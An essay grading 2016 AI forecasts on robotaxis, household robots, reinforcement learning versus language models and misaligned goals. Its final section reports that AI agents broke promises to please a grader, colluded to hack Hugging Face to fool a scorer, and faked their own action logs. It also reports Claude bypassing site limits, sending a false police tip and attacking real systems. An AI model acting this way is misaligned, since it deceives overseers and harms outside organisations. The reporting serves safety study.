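American regulators never demanded 275 million miles, so the calculation doesn't explain the delay by itself. But it does show that no company could have proved its cars safe before opening for business. Each had to start small and build up its record with passengers on board. At today's scale, with 3,600 cars instead of 100, RAND's hypothetical fleet would cover the distance in about four months. Real taxis would need longer because they stop to charge and wait for customers, and miles driven with old software are weaker evidence about the new version.

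Most problems with robotaxi services are less serious than a death, but they come in many kinds. If one ride in 10,000 went badly wrong, a demonstration of a few hundred rides would probably include no such case, while California's 51,000 daily rides would include about five.

Brooks met one of these oddities outside his house, on a steep San Francisco street. A delivery truck had a nine-foot load sticking out over its lift. A human driver would have understood the scene at once, but an empty Waymo kept trying to squeeze past. Brooks blocked it on foot three times before it turned round, probably on instructions from someone in the control room.

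Some failures appear only in large fleets. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes sent staff a request to confirm. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind and waiting cars blocked junctions. A test fleet of ten cars would not have sent enough requests to cause this. Robotaxi companies must also pay these staff, as well as gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs like closing a door that a passenger has left open, so they save less by removing drivers than the promises of 2016 implied.

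Hardware also slowed the rollout. Waymo built its main fleet by fitting sensors to Jaguars, then worked with the Chinese carmaker Geely to design a van with self-cleaning sensors. The van became available to every rider in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles only this August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

Each new place also needs its own data. Waymo's cars drove the San Francisco peninsula with people at the wheel before the company opened a driverless service there. Most of its cities rarely see snow, but Denver, where service opened in September, does, so this winter will test how well the cars handle it. Brooks reports that Waymo also pulled back from freeways in May after several safety incidents.

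Regulation probably mattered less than people in the industry often say. Texas legalised cars without drivers in 2017 and Arizona followed in 2018, yet Waymo did not open in Austin until 2025. Regulators had more influence after something went wrong. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and the company wasn't fully open about it. California suspended its permits, and General Motors abandoned the service the following year.

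### Robots at home

The panel was rightly much more cautious about household robots. By 2016 there were 16 million Roomba vacuum cleaners in use, but early hopes for other home robots had not been met. The panel blamed stairs, the cost of reliable machinery and a shortage of uses that people would pay for. It expected robots to stay limited to narrow jobs "for the foreseeable future", though it thought research on cheap robot arms might reach homes around 2025.

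Stone found in 2025 that the vacuum cleaner was still the only household robot to have really succeeded, and his forecast for the next fifteen years was much the same as the earlier one. Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, puts the company's total at 55 million cleaning robots.

The way robots learn has changed since 2016. In 2023 Google presented RT-2, which took a model pretrained on images and text from the web and trained it further on recordings of robots at work, so that it produced movements as well as words. It could follow an instruction to move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, although nobody had shown the robot who she was. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for the previous version. Many newer household robots build on this approach.

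Brooks argues that these companies are collecting the wrong data, because people handle objects largely by feeling forces, which pictures and text don't record. He also says that walking humanoids are unsafe to stand near, and that the lighter ones companies now build are too weak to hold up an elderly person. Brooks has a commercial interest in the argument because he runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, but most of these points are easy to check and several are still true.

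One of them, his January claim that every plan for humanoids in customers' homes relied on a remote operator, already looks dated. By autumn, Sunday's wheeled laundry robots were working in 20 homes with almost no remote control. That is impressive evidence about handling cloth, but it comes from a small trial, and mistakes in folding laundry do no harm.

Pretraining has therefore probably brought forward the date when robots can tidy and fold clothes, but it can't much change the order in which AI reaches the sectors. Even if a good household robot goes on sale next year, it will arrive after robotaxis and after chatbots in schools and offices. The panel's claim about narrow uses is more likely to prove wrong. It would be refuted if thousands of families bought a robot before 2030 that folded clothes, loaded the dishwasher and cleared the table.

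The panel thought that smart devices might help elderly people dress and use the toilet if robots became skilful enough with their hands. A robot doing this work has to support a person's weight and react within a fraction of a second if they slip. Brooks says that no robot today can sense and control forces well enough to do this safely, and even a model trained on everything on the web about nursing would still need a body with that ability.

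## Why language models came before general reinforcement-learning agents

A household robot was also the first project in the plans OpenAI published on 20 June 2016, six months after its founding. OpenAI wanted an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework, an agent to carry out complex tasks described in ordinary language, and a single agent to solve a wide variety of games. It gave no dates, but a grader can still judge whether the goals were achievable and whether OpenAI expected the right methods to achieve them.

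OpenAI planned to measure its progress by how well one agent did across many simulated environments, including games, robotics and language tasks. The agent would receive information and take actions in the same format in every environment. The plan treated conversation, housework and video games as versions of one problem, in which an agent acts to achieve a goal.

OpenAI saw promising algorithms for answering questions, parsing sentences and translating, but none for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions. It expected to develop "new learning algorithms and paradigms" for those tasks. That was a fair account of the field in 2016, although one important technique had already been published. As *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) recounts, Dai and Le found in 2015 that a network classified text better if it first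 trained on unlabeled text.

| Goal in 2016 | What OpenAI did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Household robot | Taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019, then closed its robotics team | Other companies run small trials in homes |
| Agent that understands language | Released ChatGPT in 2022 and agents based on language models in 2025 | Reached, by pretraining followed by RL |
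| One agent for many games | Beat the world champions at a single game, Dota 2, in 2019 | Language models can play many games, some of them badly |

The goal that OpenAI reached first was the one for which it had seen no promising algorithms.

### Universe

On 5 December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform that let an AI program use other software much as a person does, by receiving the pixels on the screen and sending back keystrokes and mouse clicks. MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) reported that Universe would include more than a thousand games, as well as browser tasks such as filling in forms and using a calendar. According to the project page for OpenAI's *Universe*, developers could add almost any existing program without special access to its internal workings.

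OpenAI hoped to develop a single agent that could use its past experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's OpenAI unveils new virtual playground to train computers* quotes the company as calling this "a major step towards general intelligence". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, expected the main product to be a general-purpose algorithm, which people could then apply to robotics, language "and whatever else". In his forecast, practice on games and websites would produce general ability first, and better language skills would follow from it.

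Jack Clark, who also worked at OpenAI, drew a broader conclusion in his newsletter, Import AI. In *Issue 19*, Clark (2016) suggested that the new strategic battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets", a departure from the usual view that data were crucial to AI. For about the next six years, however, a laboratory's most valuable asset besides computing power was a huge static dataset of text from the web.

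Outsiders had doubts at the time. Emma Brunskill, an RL specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that learning by trial and error requires a great many errors, which people can't always accept. An agent could not work out how to teach mathematics this way, she said, because "I don't want to have a million students not learn fractions". The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo said in Scientific American (2016) that a network could learn to find its way through a 3D maze but was "completely lost" if the maze's colour changed. Universe's supporters hoped that enough variety in training would fix this.

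The web tasks in Universe were called World of Bits. In the paper *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) paid online workers to write questions and record themselves answering them on real websites with a keyboard and mouse. The team stored the websites' traffic so that the pages would stay the same between attempts. Their agents completed a range of the tasks but learned partly by copying the recordings, so this was not a test of trial and error alone.

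*AgentStudio* (2024) reports that early RL agents struggled to generalise beyond the environments they had trained in. By 2018 OpenAI had moved on to Gym Retro, a collection of old console games.

### Why learning from scratch stalled

Suppose an untrained agent has to book a train ticket. It must make ten correct choices in a row, each from 20 options, and it gets a point only if it books the right ticket.

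At first the agent clicks at random, because it can't read and has no idea what a ticket is. Its chance of getting all ten choices right is

(1/20)¹⁰ = 1/10,240,000,000,000

or about one in 10 trillion. If 1,000 computers each made an attempt every ten seconds, they would need about 3,200 years on average to book the first ticket. RL works by strengthening whatever the agent did before it earned a point. Until the first point arrives, there is nothing to strengthen, so the agent goes on clicking at random.

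Now suppose that the agent starts from a pretrained language model that makes the right choice 80% of the time. Its chance of booking the ticket is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. The same 1,000 computers would book roughly 107 tickets in their first ten seconds, and RL could begin to strengthen the choices that led to them. Raising the accuracy of each choice to 95% would bring the success rate to about 60%, and 99% would bring it to about 90%.

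These numbers are only illustrative. On a real website an agent can often undo a mistake or reach the same page by several routes, which helps a random clicker, but not nearly enough to close a gap of a trillion to one. A real screen also has far more than 20 places to click, which makes random success less likely.

DQN could learn Breakout from scratch because points in that game come early and often. A paddle that moves at random will sometimes hit the ball, and the ball will usually break a brick. The ticket agent would also learn quickly if it earned a point after every correct choice, since it would need at most 20 attempts for each of the ten steps, or 200 in all. But somebody would have to write a scoring rule for each step, which is tedious for one website and would defeat the purpose of Universe if it had to be done for every program.

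Another remedy is to start with easier tasks. The agent in *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2019) practised on small instructions generated by a program. Without human demonstrations, it reached 100% success on several difficult World of Bits tasks. The test included forms with up to 100 elements and 14 million possible instructions. RL from scratch could therefore master a complicated web form.

To go from one form to the whole web, an agent needed transfer, the ability to apply old lessons in new situations. An agent that has learned to click a blue button in the top right corner has learned very little about a site where the button is green and at the bottom. People manage because both buttons say "Book", a word they knew before they saw either site. An RL agent would have to learn what each word means from its score, whereas a language model has already been trained on millions of sentences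 containing "book a ticket".

### LeCun's cake

The best-known dissent came in the same week as Universe, from Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook. He spoke at the NIPS machine-learning conference in Barcelona, which ran from 5 to 10 December 2016 (Ruder, *Highlights of NIPS 2016*). LeCun said, "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning" (Synced, *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, 2019). He compared supervised learning to the icing and RL to the cherry on top.

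LeCun used "unsupervised learning" to mean predicting any part of the data from the rest, without human labels. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) based his argument on how much a machine can learn from each example. He put the feedback in RL at a few bits per trial, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. He put supervised learning at 10 to 10,000 bits and unsupervised learning at millions, although he warned that many of those were unreliable. He wrote that RL without a model of the world worked in games but "doesn't really work in the real world".

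The ticket example shows how little an agent can learn from rare rewards. When the agent succeeds 11% of the time, the result of each attempt gives it about half a bit of information on average. When it clicks at random, it almost always fails, and the average falls to about four trillionths of a bit.

RL researchers objected to the comparison of their field to the cherry on a cake. Synced reports that people at DeepMind answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, meaning that an agent can have many reward signals. At the following year's conference, Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, showed the picture and presented a method called hindsight experience replay, which treats whatever the agent achieved as if that had been the goal. If a robot arm pushes a block to the wrong spot, for example, the program records a success at pushing it to that spot, so the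 robot learns something from every attempt. The method suits block-pushing because every push leaves the block in a position that can be treated as the goal. It would help the ticket agent much less, because random clicks would hardly ever end in a booking of any kind.

LeCun was right about which kind of learning would supply most of a system's knowledge, but he expected systems to learn from a different kind of data. His main example was video. He expected a machine to acquire common sense by predicting the next frames, and he called generative adversarial networks "extremely promising" for this. One network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. He mentioned text only briefly in his slides, as one of several kinds of data in which a machine could fill in gaps.

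The same slides contained a good reason to expect faster progress with text. A video can continue in countless ways, and LeCun explained that a simple network predicts the average of them, which looks like a blur. A language model avoids this problem because it can give a separate probability to every word in its vocabulary. He doesn't seem to have concluded that text would come first.

By February 2019 LeCun had changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised", because the data themselves provide the right answers. He predicted "massive amounts of data and very large networks". That prediction describes the following years very well, but it deserves less credit than his 2016 version because the first GPT had already appeared. LeCun later became a prominent critic of the idea that language models could lead to human-level intelligence, so he would probably not claim ChatGPT as his success.

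### Early evidence for text

Four months after releasing Universe, OpenAI published a result that favoured LeCun's side. Its researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews only to predict the next character. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), this took a month on four graphics processors. The researchers found that one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although they had trained the network without sentiment labels. By fixing that unit's value, they could make the network generate positive or negative reviews.

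The network also needed very few labelled examples. With 11, it matched an older system that had used 6,920. With the full set, it got 91.8% right on a standard test of film reviews, against a previous best of 90.2%. The researchers wrote that they were very surprised, and guessed that the effect was a general property of certain large networks that learn to predict what comes next. Three of the five authors, Sutskever, Clark and Greg Brockman, had promoted Universe.

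That guess was much better than their December forecasts, but the evidence for it was thin. The network did worse as texts became less like reviews, and it did poorly on long documents. A cautious reader in 2017 could reasonably have concluded that training a network on 82 million reviews only makes it good at reviews.

Stronger evidence on scale came that December from the Chinese company Baidu. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years' worth of processor time to measure how errors fall as the training data grow. In translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, the errors followed the same kind of curve:

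ε(m) ≈ α m^β

Here m is the amount of data, ε is the error, α is a constant, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. Better network designs lowered α but left β almost unchanged. The curves for language models were the most reliable.

Language models had the flattest learning curves, meaning that their error fell most slowly as training data grew. For models that predict words, the exponent β was about −0.066, so ten times as much text would cut the error by only 14%. For images, β was −0.35 on the same kind of error measure, so the same increase in data would cut the error by 55%. A forecaster who looked only at these slopes would have expected more progress on images than on language.

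Halving the error for words would take about 39,000 times as much text. The largest language experiments by Hestness and colleagues used 40% of a collection of roughly a billion words, so the total would be about 15 trillion. In 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, an amount that must have looked absurd in 2017. The comparison is rough because newer models have different designs. The bigger gap in the evidence was that nobody could tell from a curve of prediction errors what a model would be able to do at a given error, such as whether it could write a decent history essay.

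The first GPT, released in June 2018, learned from novels and then improved on tests that had nothing to do with novels, which answered the worry about the Amazon reviews. Radford and colleagues found that each additional layer they carried over from pretraining helped, by up to nine percentage points in total on one test of whether a sentence follows from another. Even before any further training, the model had picked up some useful knowledge of language. By mid-2018, a forecaster could see that text prediction produced transferable skills and that more data would keep improving the predictions, but would still have had to guess how far this would go.

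### How reinforcement learning came back

The method that later turned language models into chatbots also dates from 2017, and it began with games and simulated robots. In June of that year researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a second network, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. If the reward model gives clip A a total score r(A) and clip B a total score r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

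P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

For example, a score of 2 for A and 1 for B gives a 73% chance that the person will choose A. Training adjusts the scores until these chances match people's choices, and the agent then learns to earn high scores through reinforcement learning. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

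Reinforcement learning (RL) from human preferences let people train a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing its attempts, without writing a formula for a good one. The same method works for summaries and polite answers, which are just as hard to define. OpenAI applied it to a language model in 2019. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model over 100 times larger without this training. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT later that year. At this stage RL mostly changed how a model used what it had learned in pretraining.

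Reinforcement learning (RL) took on a larger role in language models when laboratories began to reward correct answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had learned through RL to work through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar experiment in more detail. DeepSeek took a pretrained model and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on an American school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

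The model already solved 16% of the problems before any RL, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. An untrained network would have produced random characters and, as with the train ticket, might never have earned a reward.

Computer use followed the same course. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, a web-browsing agent that shops and fills in forms, and that summer it combined Operator with a research tool to make ChatGPT agent. Three members of the team explained the training in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. They gave the model a virtual computer with two kinds of browser and other tools, set it hard tasks, and rewarded it for finishing them correctly and efficiently. The model learned through RL, without being told, when to use each tool. Edward Sun, one of the three, said the training used hundreds of thousands of virtual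 machines.

This sounds very much like Universe, and the team recognized the similarity, code-naming the computer-use part "World of Bits 2". Asked what had changed since 2017, Casey Chu pointed to scale and guessed that computing and training data had grown perhaps 100,000-fold. But Chu also said that the model had to be able to complete basic tasks before RL could begin, and that getting it to that point had taken two or three years. Greater scale alone wouldn't have made random clicking practical. A 100,000-fold increase would cut the wait for a first ticket from 3,200 years to about 12 days, but the wait would be 400 times longer if getting the ticket required two more choices.

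By 2026 researchers had gone back to the two problems that Shi and colleagues named in 2017: collecting varied web tasks and defining rewards for them. *WebAnything* (2026) is about building practice environments from real websites on a large scale, and *SeekJudge* (2026) is about rewarding agents that use computers. The field was also big enough for a survey, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026). Some tests have already become too easy to measure further progress. On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in phone apps, the best agent scored about 31% when the test launched in 2024, while *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports 100%.

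RL now uses a much larger share of training computation than LeCun suggested when he compared it to the cherry on a cake. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI said that it had run RL for its Grok 4 model at the scale of pretraining. LeCun's proportions still hold for the amount of data, since Isa Fulford of the ChatGPT agent team called the RL data "minuscule" compared with the pretraining data.

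### Karpathy's verdict

Andrej Karpathy worked at OpenAI in 2016 and helped to create World of Bits. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the field's years of reinforcement learning on games had been "a misstep" that early OpenAI also made. He had wanted an agent that could do an accountant's work and couldn't see how games would lead to one. He was just as critical of his own project, Universe, which he said came so early that "we shouldn't have been working on that". An agent that presses keys at random finds too few rewards to learn from, so he thinks the language model has to come first.

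Karpathy's explanation fits the ticket example and Chu's account. His criticism of his own work is more convincing than his memory of always having been suspicious of games, because that memory makes him look good and he was speaking nine years later.

Patel answered with the view of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Animals learn to cope with the world without language or anyone labeling it for them, so an AI should be able to work out what is happening on a screen. Karpathy replied that a zebra can run within minutes of its birth because evolution has already supplied much of what it needs. He sees pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. Patel objected that DNA is far too small to store a brain's connections, so evolution must mainly pass on a way of learning rather than knowledge. His objection is a serious point about what future machines might do,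 but it doesn't support the forecasts of 2016, because the forecasters had no such way of learning and didn't find one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agrees that people tried to build agents too soon. He adds that a focused effort can still get well beyond what the technology of the day would otherwise allow, even if it later stalls, and gives Atari and Universe as examples. He also disputes Karpathy's claim that people hardly use reinforcement learning for thinking, because he predicts people's behaviour better when he assumes they do.

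The best defence of the games period is that it produced methods later used to train language models. Researchers showed that learning from human preferences worked on Atari games and simulated robots before anyone tried it on a large language model. The same was true of proximal policy optimisation, an RL algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017 and later used to train the forerunner of ChatGPT. Games gave researchers an automatic score and millions of quick attempts, at a time when language models were too weak to be worth training this way. Researchers might have invented the same methods later on language models, but they would have started several years later. "Misstep" therefore seems too harsh a word for the Atari work, though about right for Universe, which needed an agent that could read.

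### Wrong, or only out of order?

Part of what forecasters expected of general agents in 2016 came true by the route they described, but after chatbots. Universe's designers expected agents to learn by reward to operate ordinary software with a screen, keyboard and mouse, and Operator did so eight years later. Clark's remark about environments and computation did not fit 2018 well, but it is a good guide to 2026, when laboratories have already used much of the web's text.

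The forecasters were wrong about where general ability would come from. Sutskever expected an algorithm that learned from games and websites to spread from there to language and robotics. Instead, models learned language first, and developers then trained them to use websites and, as with Google's RT-2, to control robots. No laboratory has produced a general agent by training a network from scratch on thousands of programs. One might still do so, since the ticket example doesn't rule out a cleverer way of exploring, but after ten years and an enormous increase in computing power, the forecast should count as a miss.

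OpenAI should get credit for including an agent that understands language among its three projects and for writing that its current ideas would not be enough, but not for expecting games to teach the agent what it needed to know.

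## Forecasts that AI systems would pursue the wrong goals

Writers on AI risk in 2014–2016 pictured much the same system that OpenAI hoped to build, an agent that learns by maximising a reward. They feared it would earn the reward in ways its designers did not want. Language models came first, so checking the warnings today means applying them to a kind of system that few of the writers had in mind.

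Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was about machines far more intelligent than people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covered accidents that ordinary machine-learning systems might cause, and warned that discussing extreme scenarios could lead to needless speculation. Its first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic, whose reports on its own models are some of the best evidence on whether AI systems pursue the wrong goals.

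Neither work gave dates for these dangers, so the verdicts below concern only how closely each claim matches what happened.

| Claim | Example from 2014–2016 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursues its goal literally | An AI told to make its sponsor happy puts electrodes in the sponsor's brain | Mostly wrong about instructions, right about scores |
| AI seeks resources and protects itself, whatever its goal | An AI resists shutdown because it could not finish its task | Partly seen |
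| AI behaves well while weak, then turns on people | An AI cooperates until nobody can stop it | Not seen, though some ingredients exist |
| AI's ability jumps suddenly | An AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days | Too early to say |
| Harmful side effects | A cleaning robot knocks over a vase that is in its way | Seen |
| Reward hacking | A robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes | Seen, much as described |
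| Work too costly to check | A robot must tell stray sweet wrappers from stray phones without always asking | Seen |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot tries putting a wet mop in a power socket | Partly seen, in another form |
| Unfamiliar conditions | A robot that learned in an office is dangerous in a factory | Seen |

### Knowing what people mean

In Bostrom's example, the AI at first makes its sponsor happy by giving helpful answers and earning money. Once it is clever enough, it finds that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would produce happiness more reliably. A chatbot asked today how to please a project's sponsor will suggest regular updates and meeting the deadline. Language models learned what people usually mean by such requests from their training text, without anyone having to write a definition of happiness.

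In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 undercut the classic case for worry. Earlier writers had thought it extremely hard to specify what people value, because any formula would leave something out and a powerful machine would exploit the gap. But GPT-4 could judge whether an outcome was good or bad about as well as an ordinary person, and developers could use its answers as their specification. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem was close to solved well before machines became dangerously capable. He did not claim that earlier writers expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

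Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others replied that understanding a goal differs from pursuing it. They had always expected a capable AI to know what people wanted, and thought the hard part would be making it act on that knowledge. Bostrom drew the same distinction in 2014, years before ChatGPT. He wrote that the AI might well realise that its programmers had not meant it to use electrodes, but would use them anyway because its goal was happiness, not doing what the programmers intended.

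Barnett still has a point, because Bostrom also stressed how hard it would be to define a word like "happiness" in computer code, and that difficulty has largely gone. But Barnett also argues that language models are already general AIs that do what people want and aren't just pretending to. To test that claim, researchers need a case in which a model knows what its developers want but believes that something else will earn the reward.

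### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader often scores the model's answers. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended, a model that follows the developers' intentions behaves the same as one that aims for a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

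The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of one version, each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

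The researchers then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed that tool to finish. They ran each test about 300 times and counted the broken promises.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

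One late copy wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, then made the promise and broke it without telling the user. This is the difference Yudkowsky had in mind between understanding a goal and pursuing it, although the researchers picked that transcript as a striking example.

A sceptic might suspect that later versions simply absorb documents better and obey any authority they read about. To check, Højmark and colleagues also used harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They measured the gap in log-odds:

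Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Here p is how often the model uses a style when the grader favours it and the rival authority opposes it, and q is how often it does so when the grader opposes it and the rival favours it. This scale keeps a gap from shrinking just because a style was already very common or very rare. The broken-promise gaps would be about 0.7 and 4.2 on this scale. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gap in the grader's favour rose during training, while the gaps between the other authorities changed relatively little. RL apparently made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

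The result has limits. OpenAI's safety training might have removed some of the effect before release, and the rise was small or uncertain on two of the four main programming tests. The researchers had also planted the beliefs, which were false. Still, the tendency appeared in more than one model. Training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in another, Kimi K2.5.

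In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. One cause it listed was that a measure that usually tracks success stops doing so when a system optimizes it strongly. For example, a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies might pour bleach down the drain. A programming model does much the same when it alters a test so that its code passes. The model interprets the words "fix the bug" correctly but still optimizes its score literally, so Bostrom's example of an AI that implants electrodes in people's brains to make them happy is a better guide to this behavior than his critics allow.

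### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, but meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. Instead, hundreds of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

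*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and the third works at Redwood Research, a research organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

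Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30–40% of the practice programs could not be exploited through the specified weakness and the instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in explaining what went wrong. Part of the remedy may be to let an agent report that a task is impossible without counting that as a failure.

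The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They wrongly believed that it would read the record of their work and disqualify answers obtained the wrong way. Early news reports said that the agents were after the answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that they had worked out within hours how to produce the answer to any task.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described a cleaning robot that might cover a mess with something it can't see through. The agents in 2026 tried to hide what they had done by tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked entries, and those they found were small, obvious trials. In the reasoning the investigators saw, the agents always meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, but people would have read the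 same records.

The agents' reasoning also showed that they knew the attack was out of bounds and unethical. At the attack's height, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in anyway. This is stronger evidence against Barnett's larger claim than the o3 experiment, because nobody had planted false beliefs and one of the models was already publicly available. However, that model's usual protections against hacking were off, and models never face such a situation in millions of ordinary requests.

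The investigation ran into the problem of work that takes too much time and effort to check. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so they had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although that model had taken part in the attack. The agents made errors that took some time to catch, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. They could not question the main model, and their remit did not cover how its training had produced the behaviour.

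Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, weeks before the breakout, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The company has since added monitoring that covers an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step alone.

### Cheating or rebellion

Many headlines said the agents had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed. "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically," he said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). OpenAI likewise described the agents' actions as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the tests.

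Woodward is right that nobody has found evidence of intent to harm Hugging Face or to escape human control permanently. The known damage was also limited. Stokel-Walker reported in July that the intruders had accessed several login credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face had found no changes to its public models. But Woodward's statement that the system "was asked to do something, and it did it" leaves out the rules it broke. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means a machine with malicious goals of its own. He notes that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

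The forecasts of 2014–2016 never depended on malice, so calling the agents' behavior cheating doesn't count against them. Bostrom's AI, for example, implants the electrodes to make its sponsor happy. The agents' behavior fits reward hacking very well, and it also fits the claim that an AI will seek access and tools because they help with almost any goal. It is much weaker evidence for an AI takeover, since the agents were, as far as anyone knows, only trying to pass a test.

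### Real websites and mistaken surroundings

Anthropic's models also strayed into real systems, as OpenAI's had. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

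In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. A designer who penalises a robot for breaking vases may not think to penalise a web agent for interfering in a murder inquiry. Because of such oversights, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* doubted that anyone could list every side effect in advance.

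Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than its earlier incidents. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

The earlier incidents are a better test of the claim about unfamiliar conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. Behaviour that suited an exercise became harmful outside it, as an office robot's habits might on a factory floor.

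Anthropic tested whether Claude would stop if it had better evidence that the systems were real. It edited one transcript to make this clearer, and its Claude Mythos 5 model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. An innocent mistake about whether the systems were real therefore explains only part of what happened.

Estimates of how often this happens differ enormously. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, first with an automated filter and then with Claude, and found no further incident as severe as those four. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, about 21%, in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. In those tests, the model was trying to hack, its safeguards were off, and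 it had deliberately been given internet access. In most of the 481 million transcripts, it had no comparable opportunity, so neither figure shows what an ordinary user should expect.

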